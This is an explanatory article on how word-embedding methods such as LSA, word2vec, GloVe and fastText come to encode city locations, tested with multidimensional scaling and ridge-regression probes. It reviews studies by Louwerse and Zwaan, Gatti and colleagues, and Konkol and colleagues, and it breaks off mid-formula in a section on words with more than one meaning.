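# City locations and object sizes in word embeddings: what text statistics record about the physical world

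## How word counts become word vectors

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. A computer program calculates the numbers from a large body of text, based mostly on which words appear near each other. Researchers have used the vectors for city names to recover rough maps, and the vectors for objects to recover a ranking by size, even though the program was given no maps or measurements.

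The methods rest on the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings, which most accounts credit to the American linguist Zellig Harris. In Britain, J. R. Firth expressed much the same idea in a line that textbooks still quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". By the late 1980s there was enough machine-readable newswire to check this by counting, and Church and Hanks did so in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990). One of their examples is "bank", which appears with "money", "loan" and "robbery" in some texts and with "river", "swim" and "boat" in others. The hypothesis concerns only similarity of meaning, so whether a word's contexts also reflect physical quantities such as distance and weight is an empirical question.

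### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Counting how often words occur together requires deciding how close they must be. This is usually done with a window, a short stretch of text around each word, and two words co-occur when they fall inside the same window. Church and Hanks chose five words as a compromise between narrower windows, which pick out fixed phrases such as "bread and butter", and wider ones, which bring out relations of meaning.

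Raw counts mislead, because common words co-occur with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the share of windows that contain both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each word. A PMI of 0 means the two words appear together as often as unrelated words of the same frequencies would, and each point above 0 doubles that rate.

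For example, suppose a corpus (a body of text) yields 1,000,000 windows. Memphis appears in 1,000 of them, Nashville in 2,000 and Chicago in 10,000. Memphis shares 40 windows with Nashville and 40 with Chicago.

| Pair | Shared windows | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Nashville | 40 | 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Memphis, Chicago | 40 | 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 | 4 | 2.0 |

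Nashville and Chicago are equally close to Memphis by raw counts. PMI puts Nashville closer, because Chicago appears in so much text on all subjects that it would occur near Memphis fairly often by chance. The same effect appears in real text. In 15 million words of Associated Press stories from 1987, Church and Hanks found "doctors" with "nurses" 30 times, for a score of 10.7, and "a" with "doctors" 41 times, for a score of only 0.95.

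PMI is unreliable at low counts. A single chance co-occurrence of two rare words can produce a huge score, so Church and Hanks ignored any pair that they saw five times or fewer. If two words never co-occur, their PMI is minus infinity, because it is the logarithm of zero. A common fix, positive PMI, replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg's rationale, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), is that people easily think of positive associations ("Canada" and "snow") but find it much harder to think of negative ones ("Canada" and "desert"). However, positive PMI gives the names of two distant towns that never appear in the same window the same score as two town names that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts.

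### From a table of counts to a short list of numbers

Each row of a PMI table is already a very long vector for its word. With the 189,533-word vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg took from Wikipedia, the full table has about 36 billion cells. An embedding method compresses each row to a few hundred numbers.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an early method for turning word counts into vectors. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied it to 30,473 articles from an encyclopedia for young students, using at most the first 2,000 characters of each. They built a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each article, where each cell held the number of times the word occurs in the article. They added one to each count, took the logarithm, and divided it by the word's entropy, a measure of how evenly the word is spread over the articles, so that words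 found everywhere would have little influence. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table's variation each one accounts for. Landauer and Dumais kept about the first 300 and dropped the rest. No other table built from 300 patterns comes closer to the original in squared error. Each word's vector is its 300 weights on these patterns.

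Dropping patterns makes the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts more alike. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom occur together, but both occur with "cars", so describing each word with only 300 numbers gives the two words similar vectors. Landauer and Dumais explain the principle with an example about three houses. Jack looks down from a hill and tells Jill that he estimates house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. Jill plots a triangle. Jack then mentions that all three houses stand on one straight road, so his estimates must contain errors, and Jill revises them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions improved all three estimates.

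Compressing the table greatly improved results in practice. On 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, LSA answered 64.4% correctly, against an average of 64.5% for applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5%, the uncompressed table 16%, and a version with only two or three dimensions 13%. Two or three dimensions would be enough for a map, so any geographic information in the vectors is mixed with a lot of other information.

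Word2vec, which Google released in 2013, learns vectors directly from running text, without building a table of counts. Its skip-gram model goes through the text one word at a time and tries to predict each word's neighbours. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) refined this model into its usual form. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. The score for a pair of words is the dot product of the two relevant vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The basic version turns these scores into probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which requires summing 100,000 to 10 million terms at every step.

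Negative sampling avoids that sum. For each real pair in the text, the program draws k random words as fake neighbours, with k between 2 and 20 depending on the size of the corpus, and adjusts the vectors so that real pairs score high and fake ones low. It also skips most occurrences of very common words, because "Paris" is a more informative neighbour of "France" than "the" is. At the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. When training ends, the program outputs the centre vectors. A kind of geography was visible in them from the start. When Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain" and added "France", the nearest word was "Paris", though they had given the program no explicit information about what a capital is.

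Predicting neighbours sounds like a different business from counting them. Levy and Goldberg proved that it is very nearly the same one. Take a single pair of words and call its dot product x. The real examples of the pair push x up, in proportion to how often the pair occurs. The fakes push x down, in proportion to k times the number of meetings that chance would produce. The two forces balance when

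eˣ = observed meetings / (k × meetings expected by chance)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

x = PMI − log k

With k = 5, the invented counts for Memphis and Nashville give eˣ = 40 / (5 × 2) = 4, so x = 1.39 (in natural logarithms). For Memphis and Chicago, they give eˣ = 40 / (5 × 10) = 0.8, so x = −0.22. Skip-gram therefore factorises a shifted PMI table. It finds two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the table's entries, without constructing the table itself.

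The equality is exact only when the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell. In practice they are too short, so they only approximate it, and training fits frequent pairs at the expense of rare ones. In Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia runs with five fake pairs per real pair, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000.

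GloVe, from Stanford, goes back to explicit counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, begin with ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about a twelfth as likely. "Water" goes with both and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios are close to 1. If differences between vectors are to reproduce such ratios, then for each pair of words the dot product, plus a fixed offset for each word, should equal the logarithm of the pair's count. The program minimises the squared misses:

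sum over all pairs of f(X) × (w · c + b + b′ − log X)²

X is the pair's count, w and c are the two words' vectors, and b and b′ are the offsets. The weight f(X) is small for rare, noisy pairs and stops growing at a count of 100. The window covers ten words on either side, and each time two words occur d words apart, they add 1/d to their pair's count. The offsets can account for how common each word is, so the dot product is again close to PMI. A word's final vector is the sum of its two trained vectors.

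The choice of corpus matters especially for place names. Vectors trained on Wikipedia did better than vectors trained on a much larger newswire collection on a set of analogy questions that included many cities and countries. Pennington and colleagues think this is probably because Wikipedia has a fairly thorough article on most such places.

LSA, word2vec and GloVe learn only from pairwise co-occurrence, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. The paper traces the map-like layout of place names to the leading patterns in co-occurrence counts. FastText is a partial exception. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) kept the skip-gram objective with negative sampling but built each word's vector by summing vectors for its fragments, which are three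 to six characters long. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of "where", whose three-character fragments are "whe", "her" and "ere", plus "wh" with a start-of-word marker and "re" with an end-of-word marker. The whole word also has its own vector.

The fragments let fastText produce a vector for a word that never occurred in training, and they help with rare words. They raised the rank correlation with human similarity ratings (where 100 is perfect agreement) from 43 to 47 on a set of rare English words, but lowered it from 72 to 71 on a set of common ones. Because "Nashville" and "Knoxville" both end in "ville", their vectors share a component before the program has processed any sentences about either city, so spelling may slightly affect a map made from fastText vectors.

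All four methods produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Memphis", for example, has a single vector that combines uses of the name for the city in Tennessee and for the ancient capital of Egypt. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) contrasts static methods with contextual ones such as BERT, a neural network that usually gives a word a different vector in each context.

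### What cosine similarity leaves out

The standard way to compare two word vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

As Landauer and Dumais point out, the cosine adds up the overlap on every dimension and gives each dimension the same weight. The result is a single score for overall similarity. Memphis and Nashville might score high because they are close together, because they are in the same state, or because people write about the music of both, and the cosine does not separate these reasons. An ant and an elephant are both animals but differ greatly in size, and the cosine combines that similarity and difference into one number.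 The individual numbers in a vector do not normally represent latitude or size.

Researchers have three main ways of extracting a property such as location or size from word vectors. Multidimensional scaling uses the similarities between city names to place the cities on a plane, with cities closer together when their names have higher similarity. A linear probe predicts latitude or longitude from a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, using weights that the researcher fits on cities of known position. Semantic projection scores an object by where its vector falls along the line between the vectors for two opposites, such as "small" and "large".

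### How to judge a read-out

All three give numbers that have to be compared with the true values. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. A rank correlation does the same with the items' ranks instead of their values, which suits questions such as whether larger animals are ranked higher.

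R² is stricter. It is the share of the variance in a quantity that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If three cities are at latitudes 30, 40 and 50, predictions of 32, 40 and 48 have squared errors that sum to 8. The squared distances from the mean sum to 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96. Predictions of 60, 70 and 80 correlate perfectly with the true latitudes, but each is 30 degrees too high, and R² is −12.5. Predicting the mean for every city gives an R² of 0. Correlation measures only how well the predictions match the pattern of the true values, while R² also depends on whether they have the right scale and starting point.

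Neither means much if the researcher computes it on the same cities that set the weights. A probe with 300 weights can usually match the latitudes of 100 cities exactly, even when the vectors are random numbers. To guard against this, the researcher holds out some items, fits the probe on the others, and scores it only on the held-out ones. Karkada and colleagues show how much the error on training items can differ from the error on held-out items, using a probe that predicts the date of a historical year from that year's vector. They let the probe use more and more components of the vectors. When the number of components reached the number of years in the training set, the error on those years dropped to almost nothing, and the error on the held-out years peaked.

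## Drawing a map from similarities between city names

Stories about Memphis probably mention Nashville more often than Seattle, since neighbouring cities share highways and employers. If that holds across a country, a table of how similarly city names are used in text should resemble a table of the distances between the cities. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together" on newspapers, which seldom explain where cities are.

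Louwerse and Zwaan chose 50 of the largest US cities and took random samples of 3 to 5 million words each from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, all from 1994 to 1996. In samples this small, two particular cities may never appear in the same paragraph, but LSA can still give their names similar vectors. They treated each paragraph as a document, kept the usual 300 dimensions, and calculated the cosine between every two cities. This produced a 50-by-50 table covering 1,225 different pairs.

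### From a table to a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) converts such a table into a picture. The researcher first turns the cosines into dissimilarities, so that similar names get low values. The program then places the 50 cities on a plane, compares the distances between them with the dissimilarities in the table, and shifts the cities to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this until further shifts make almost no difference. The standard measure of the remaining mismatch is stress:

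stress = √[ sum of (map distance − dissimilarity)² / sum of (map distance)² ]

A stress of 0 means that the distances on the map match the table exactly. Louwerse and Zwaan's three maps had stresses of .32 to .35, so a typical mismatch was about a third the size of a typical distance. Information in the vectors that isn't about location distorts the map. For example, "New York" and "New Orleans" had a cosine of .88, apparently because both names contain "new". Another example is "Washington", which is also the name of a state.

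Louwerse and Zwaan also checked whether any one of the 300 LSA dimensions matched longitude. The best match was dimension 111 for the New York Times, 104 for the Wall Street Journal and 96 for the Los Angeles Times. None of the three beat the best MDS result by much, even though picking the best of 300 dimensions after the fact inflates the apparent match. The geographic information is spread over many dimensions, and the table of cosines combines it.

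### Comparing the map with the real one

An MDS map has no scale in miles and can come out tilted, so it needs some adjustment before anyone can compare it with an atlas. Bidimensional regression makes the adjustment and scores the result. If x and y are a city's coordinates on the MDS map, its predicted position is

longitude = a₁ + b₁x − b₂y

latitude = a₂ + b₂x + b₁y

The two a's shift the map, and the two b's rotate and resize it. The regression finds the four values that bring the predicted positions as close as possible to the true ones. Its r² works like an ordinary R², except that the errors are distances on a plane. An affine version uses six values, so it can also stretch the map more in one direction than the other, slant it, or reflect it. Because both versions fit so few values, they are much less likely to overfit 50 cities than a probe with 300 weights is.

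The table shows the correlations that Louwerse and Zwaan found, including those for a larger collection of text and a group of students.

| Source of the estimates | Longitude | Latitude | Both together | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | .61 | .32 | .53 | .85 |
| New York Times | .29 | .40 | .28 | .84 |
| Los Angeles Times | .32 | .44 | .43 | .61 |
| Trillion-word corpus | .36 | .32 | .32 | – |
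| 28 students | .81 | .83 | .56 | .51 |

All of these are statistically significant, but the maps are rough. Squaring the figures for both coordinates together shows that the Wall Street Journal map accounts for 28% of the variance in the cities' positions, the Los Angeles Times map for 18% and the New York Times map for 8%.

The estimated locations tended to be more accurate for cities that the newspapers mentioned more often. In the New York Times, the seven most frequent names had an r of .59 and the 33 least frequent an r of .24. This is plausible, since more mentions give LSA more contexts, but the groups of frequent cities are too small to prove much. With five cities, the size of the group in two of the newspapers, even random points would give an average r of nearly .5, because the regression rotates and scales the points to fit as well as possible.

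### How the students did

The students were undergraduates from Memphis and its suburbs. Each marked the 50 cities on a sheet of paper that showed a pair of axes but no borders, and then estimated each city's population. They scored .56 on both coordinates together, and Louwerse and Zwaan found no significant difference between this score and that of any of the newspapers. But the students scored much higher than the newspapers on latitude alone and on longitude alone.

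The four-value regression may explain part of this odd result. It uses a single scale for both directions, so a student who draws the country too tall or too narrow scores badly even if every city is in the right order from west to east and from south to north. The newspapers therefore match the students only on the measure where the students do worst.

The estimates from the newspapers also correlated with the students' estimates. For latitude in the New York Times, this correlation was .59. If the two sets of estimates were correlated only because both partly follow the real map, the correlation would be about .83 × .40, or .33. The actual correlation is higher than the expected one for both coordinates in all three newspapers, so the two sets of estimates seem to share some errors. Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that people may learn some geography from how cities occur together in what they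 read, but the correlations would look the same if journalists and students had the same misconceptions.

Another similarity to people is that the newspapers nearer a region placed its cities less accurately. The two New York papers did better than the Los Angeles Times on western cities, and the Los Angeles Times did better further east. Friedman and colleagues had earlier found that Texans had a greater bias than Canadians from Alberta when they estimated the locations of places in Mexico. The newspaper result is weak evidence, though. Only three of the 50 cities are in the Northeast, and on a scale from 0 to 100 the newspapers' average latitude error was 44.5. Two positions picked at random from such a scale differ by 33 on average, so the MDS axis may well have been upside down for part of the comparison.

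For population, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often each newspaper mentioned each city, without using vectors. The counts correlated with census figures at .61 to .85, compared with .51 for the students' estimates. New York accounts for much of this, since it has by far the most people and the most mentions. Leaving it out of the published counts lowers the New York Times correlation from .84 to .40. The students' figure is also puzzling, because their average estimates, which the study lists for each city, correlate with the census at about .78. Mentions reflect how newsworthy a city is, and population is only one reason for that. The Los Angeles Times sample mentioned "Washington" 2,404 times, more often than "New York" (1,844) or "Los Angeles" (948), though Washington had only about 600,000 inhabitants.

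### Ruling out other explanations

Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state. LSA could therefore give Memphis and Nashville similar vectors simply because "Tennessee" follows both, in which case the maps would be a by-product of newspaper style. To test this, Louwerse and Zwaan turned to a Google collection of short word sequences from a trillion words of text. They counted how often two of the cities occurred within the same four or five words and gave the raw counts to the MDS program, without LSA. The r was .32, within the range of the three newspapers. The pattern therefore does not depend on LSA or on the format of newspaper stories, though the method needed about 250,000 times as much text to find it. (Whether city names have to occur near each other at all is a separate question, which bears on why the maps exist.)

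Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, repeated the LSA procedure with Chinese books, mostly on history and philosophy, and an Arabic corpus of mostly history and fiction. The estimated city positions correlated with the true ones at .57 for 48 large cities in China and .53 for 50 in the Middle East. When they paired the estimated and true positions at random, 1,000 times for each region, the average correlation was only .13, so chance does not explain the results. The effect is also not peculiar to English, the United States or news reports. How often a city was mentioned also correlated with its population, at .47 in China and .61 in the Middle East.

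The texts could still contain plain statements of geography, such as "Beijing is north of Shanghai". Louwerse and colleagues think these are very unlikely to explain the results, because the books cover so many subjects and because LSA is not very sensitive to such cues. They did not test this by removing the statements.

The published coordinates for the Middle East show how crude a map with an r of .53 can be. Mecca and Aleppo almost coincide on the text-based map although they are more than 1,600 km apart, while Baghdad and Tehran, only about 700 km apart, are placed far from each other. Most Iranian cities form one cluster, most Iraqi cities form another, and the Saudi and Syrian cities are mixed together in a third. A map can thus score this well by mainly sorting cities by country, with little information about where each city lies within its country.

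*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) applied the approach to Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and found that co-occurrences of place names predicted the longitude and latitude of places in Middle-earth. The pattern can therefore arise without real travel or trade, and a few novels are enough text to show it. But the novels describe long journeys from place to place, so they are a much more geographical source than a financial newspaper.

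Louwerse and Benesh also compared people who had read the books with people who had memorised a map of Middle-earth. The two groups placed the cities similarly, but the estimates from word statistics were closer to the readers' answers than to the map learners'. This is better evidence than the Memphis experiment that people learn geography from text, because the researchers knew which source each group had used.

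The method can be used on text that no one can read. In *Archaeology Through Computational Linguistics*, Recchia and Louwerse applied it to undeciphered inscriptions from the Indus Valley Civilization and predicted the relative locations of archaeological sites from the signs on artefacts found there.

### Finding north

MDS receives only a table of dissimilarities, and many maps can fit the same table. Suppose city B is 3 units from city A, city C is 4 units from A, and B and C are 5 units apart. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (3, 0), C can be at (0, 4) or (0, −4). Both positions give the same three distances, so the table doesn't determine whether C is north or south of the others. Rotating the map also leaves the distances unchanged. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed.

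Three cities with known locations are enough to place the map correctly. Two fix its position, angle and scale, and the third, anywhere off the line through the first two, shows which mirror image is correct. Louwerse and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows where one Chinese city is could work out the positions of the others from text, but the map could still rotate around that city and grow or shrink.

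Direction words are another solution, and they require no known locations. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, took fastText vectors for 25 European capitals and for the four points of the compass, and calculated

linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

linguistic longitude = cos(city, East) − cos(city, West)

A city gets a high linguistic latitude if its vector is more similar to the vector for "North" than to the vector for "South". Subtracting one cosine from the other cancels a city's general similarity to direction words. For example, a city with cosines of .30 and .22 and a city with cosines of .50 and .42 both score .08. The formulas contain no coordinates, so north and south cannot change places as they can in MDS.

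Gatti and colleagues did this in eight languages, including English, Italian and Norwegian. True latitude explained 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude (a correlation of about .5), and true longitude explained 10% of the variance in linguistic longitude (about .3). Both effects were statistically significant, so direction words carry some information about absolute position, but most of the variation in the scores comes from something else. "East" and "West" also referred to political blocs in Europe for decades, so a high linguistic longitude for Warsaw might partly reflect politics.

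In two further experiments, Gatti and colleagues tested whether the distortions in the linguistic map match those in people's mental maps. They showed 43 Italian students the names of two Italian cities at a time and asked which was further north. The students were more accurate when the true difference in latitude was larger, and true latitude predicted their accuracy better than linguistic latitude did. However, linguistic latitude was the better predictor of how quickly they gave correct answers. Another 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. Again, the true map better predicted accuracy, while the linguistic map better predicted speed.

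From this, Gatti and colleagues conclude that people could form mental maps without a brain system dedicated to space. The effects on response times are too small to support such a strong conclusion. In the first experiment, linguistic latitude explained 7% of the variance in response times and true latitude 5%. In the second, both models explained 2% or less, and the linguistic model was only slightly better on the criterion the researchers used to choose between them. People may also have responded faster to some pairs of cities because the cities differ in another way that text reflects. A 2024 follow-up by Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues, *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components*, therefore also measured the shortest train journey between Italian cities, to separate travel time from distance in text.

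Direction words work much less well inside a city. *A map of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used the names of 1,083 underground stations in Berlin, London, Madrid, Milan and Paris. Stations further apart had names with less similar vectors in every city except Madrid, where the relation was not significant. The formulas with direction words gave significant results for latitude (p = .006) and longitude (p = .048), but with so many stations, even a tiny effect can be significant. The reported statistics imply that linguistic latitude and longitude each accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the stations' true positions.

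Anceresi and colleagues give several reasons why stations are harder to map than capitals. People write about them less, and many have names with other meanings. The vector for "Angel", a station in north London, mostly reflects texts about heavenly beings. FastText also represents names of several words, such as "Elephant & Castle", poorly because it builds a vector for the whole phrase from fragments of its spelling.

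London's official underground map is a diagram that straightens the lines and alters the distances. Many more people have seen the diagram than an accurate map of the stations, so text might reflect the diagram rather than the actual locations. Anceresi and colleagues found that the vectors matched both layouts equally well. However, station coordinates on the diagram and on the ground correlate at .95, so the test could hardly have distinguished between them.

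### Better settings and known towns

The quality of the first newspaper maps depended partly on choices that Louwerse and Zwaan had made by convention, so the maps did not show how much geography the text contained. In *Grounding the Ungrounded* (2014), Recchia and Louwerse varied those choices, using the same three newspapers and 50 cities. They kept only articles that mentioned at least one of the cities. Removing the shortest articles helped most, and at the best cut-off the average r over the three newspapers was .66, compared with .41 in the original study. LSA worked best with 200 dimensions, not 300. It did far worse with only two, so the reduction to a flat map has to come after LSA has compared the words.

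The figure of .66 is somewhat optimistic, because Recchia and Louwerse chose the settings that scored best on the same 50 cities, without testing them on other cities. Results also varied widely, with r as low as .24 at some cut-offs for article length. They scored the maps with the affine regression, whose two extra values can only improve the fit. If the original study used the simpler version, part of the gain comes from the scoring.

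Their next experiment imitated a reader who knows the map of the United States and comes across one unfamiliar city name. They fixed 49 cities at their true positions and converted the remaining city's cosines with them into distances, rescaled to have the same average and spread as real distances. The program then found the location that best fitted these distances. They repeated this for every city. The best r was .68, hardly higher than before, but r now stayed between .63 and .68 whatever the cut-off for article length. Each city was in effect held out, since its own coordinates weren't used to place it, although the researchers still picked the best setting afterwards.

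A much larger improvement came from more text and more known places. Recchia and Louwerse took 1,283 US towns and cities with at least 20,000 inhabitants, leaving out names that two such places share and names that are also ordinary English words. They gave the program the coordinates of these places and treated those of the original 50 cities as unknown. They used PMI to measure association in the Google collection of word sequences.

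To place Memphis, for example, the program lists the k known towns with the highest PMI with "Memphis" and finds the place closest to all of them. It discards any town more than 600 miles from that place and averages the latitudes and longitudes of the rest. If nine of ten towns were in Tennessee and Arkansas and the tenth was in Oregon, the program would ignore the tenth. This step guards against the inflated PMI scores that rare names can get by chance.

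The correlation r ranged from .78 to .91 for k between 1 and 20, and the average error in distance was smallest with ten towns. The estimates also agreed better with the maps the Memphis students had drawn. Their median correlation with a student's map was .77, compared with .54 to .57 for the maps made from newspaper text alone.

Recchia and Louwerse caution that this does not show PMI is a better method than LSA, because the experiment used far more text and far more known locations. The program used the text only to find which towns a city belongs with, and took the coordinates from a government database. An average of known positions always falls among those positions, so the program could place Honolulu correctly only because the list included other places in Hawaii. A fitted linear map, by contrast, uses known cities to find weights that turn any city's vector into coordinates.

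## Predicting coordinates with a fitted linear map

Multidimensional scaling uses everything that makes two city names similar, whether or not it has to do with location. A researcher who already knows where some of the cities are can be more selective, and look for the directions in the vector space along which location varies. A linear probe for latitude has the form

latitude = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀

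where the x's are the numbers in a city's vector and the w's are the fitted weights. Together the weights define a direction, and a city's predicted latitude depends only on how far its vector lies along it. Two cities can differ in every other respect and still get the same latitude. A second set of weights gives longitude. Because the true coordinates set the weights, the map comes out the right way up and in degrees, unlike an MDS map.

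The linear map is fitted using the true coordinates of some cities, so only its accuracy on held-out cities shows how much of the geography comes from the text.

### Why the weights need a penalty

Ordinary regression picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors. If X is a table with one row per city and one column per dimension, and y is the list of latitudes (both with their averages subtracted, which removes the need for b), the best weights are

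β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

With more dimensions than cities, XᵀX has no inverse. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains that infinitely many sets of weights then fit the known cities exactly, so the data can't determine which to use. Having slightly more cities than dimensions helps little. Suppose two of the numbers in the vectors are almost identical for every known city. Weights of 1,000 and −999 on them predict those cities about as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But if the two numbers differ by 0.1 in a new city, that difference moves its predicted latitude by about 100 degrees with the large weights and 0.05 degrees with the small ones.

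Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where the first term is the sum of squared errors, the second is the sum of squared weights, and λ sets how much the second one counts. The solution is

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any λ above zero the inverse exists and there is exactly one answer.

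The penalty shrinks weak patterns in the vectors far more than strong ones. Singular value decomposition splits X into components, each with a strength d, and ridge regression multiplies each component's contribution to the predictions by d²/(d² + λ). With λ = 10, a component with d² = 90 keeps 90% of its contribution, while one with d² = 1 keeps 9%. The predictions therefore depend mainly on the large differences between city vectors and very little on the small ones, where an apparent link to latitude is more likely to be due to chance.

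Raising λ reduces how much the probe fits noise, but too large a λ pulls every prediction towards the average. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the aim as accepting a little bias in exchange for a possibly large drop in variance. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the known cities into, say, ten groups, fit the probe on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this for each group and keep the λ with the lowest error. They do not use the held-out cities to choose λ.

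### Placing cities on a globe

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used this method to compare embeddings with the world, because most tests compare them with human judgements. They started with a list of 640 cities and removed multi-word names, names missing from the embeddings, and names they recognised as ambiguous, which left 440. For fitting, they hand-picked 124 often-mentioned cities spread evenly across the globe, and they kept the other 316 for testing. Most of the vectors had 300 dimensions, more than twice the number of cities used for fitting, so the penalty was essential.

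Longitude is awkward to predict as a single number because it jumps at the date line. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours, but their longitudes are about 178 and −172. Konkol and colleagues avoided the problem by treating each city as a point on a sphere of radius 1, with three coordinates:

y = (cos lat × cos lon, cos lat × sin lon, sin lat)

They then looked for a table of weights T that turns the city vectors X into positions W:

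W = XT

T has a row for each dimension and three columns, and it minimises ‖XT − Y‖² + α‖T‖², where Y holds the true positions. This is ridge regression with three targets, with α in the role of λ. The predicted points usually lie above or below the surface, so the researchers rescaled each to length 1 and measured its error along the ground:

error = r · arccos(w · y)

Here r is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and w · y is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true positions. If these are a quarter of the way round the world apart, w · y is 0 and the error is 10,007 km, which is also the average error when cities are placed at random.

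| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Nearest ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 | 1,159 | 42% |
| FastText | 1,686 | 1,429 | 34% |
| Positive PMI, compressed with SVD | 1,869 | 1,487 | 33% |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 1,985 | 1,642 | 27% |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 2,044 | 1,681 | 26% |
| Skip-gram, two-word window | 2,279 | 1,762 | 28% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 | 2,116 | 22% |
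| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 3,240 | 2,464 | 18% |
| Random vectors | 10,040 | 10,422 | 3% |
| Random placement | 10,007 | 10,007 | 3% |

The last column gives the share of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the predicted map that are also among its ten nearest in reality. The best mean error, 1,437 km, is about the distance from London to Rome. Random vectors fitted the same way did no better than random placement, so the geographic information in the other rows must come from the text.

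Random placement is an easy standard to beat, though, because cities are bunched together on land. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared a linear probe with one fitted after shuffling the coordinates among the cities, which is a stricter test. Using word2vec vectors for 3,527 cities, they got a mean error of 3,447 km with the real coordinates, about half the 6,870 km they got with shuffled ones. The shuffled error is probably that large because a probe with no real pattern to learn predicts something close to the average position of all cities.

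Surprisingly, LSA, the oldest method, came first. LSA counts words over whole documents, while most of the others use a window of a few words. Results from the three skip-gram models suggest that the size of the context explains this, since the error fell from 3,240 km with grammatically related words as context to 2,279 km with two words on either side and 1,985 km with five. An article about a city is likely to name its region and country, but often not right beside the city's name. The evidence is only suggestive, because Konkol and colleagues trained LSA themselves and downloaded most of the other vectors, which were trained on different collections of text.

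Longer vectors gave more accurate coordinates. GloVe trained on 6 billion words had a mean error of 3,776 km with 50 dimensions, 3,177 km with 100, 2,756 km with 200 and 2,604 km with 300. The error for LSA fell quickly up to 300 dimensions and slightly further up to 600, then levelled off. Karkada and colleagues similarly found that each additional vector component let a probe predict historical years more precisely. In the newspaper maps made with MDS, however, 200 LSA dimensions worked better than 300, probably because the cosine weights every dimension equally, whereas a probe can give useless dimensions weights near zero.

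### Names with more than one meaning

With most of the embeddings, the linear map placed about 90% of the cities within 2,500 km of their true position, and the rest were much further off. Konkol and colleagues found that how often Wikipedia mentioned a city made no clear difference to the error, and that it didn't matter whether the name was also an ordinary word, as with Phoenix. They checked the worst cases by hand and found that most of the names also belonged to something more famous. "Kobe" can mean the Japanese port or the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and "Bismarck" can mean the capital of North Dakota or the German chancellor. Other errors came from places such as Midland that share a name with a place of similar size. London was not a problem, because the English city is much more famous than the other places with that name.

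A result from Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, explains where such cities end up. They proved, under a simplified model of how people produce text, that the vector of a word with two senses is approximately a weighted average of the vectors that the senses would have had separately:

v ≈ [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₂

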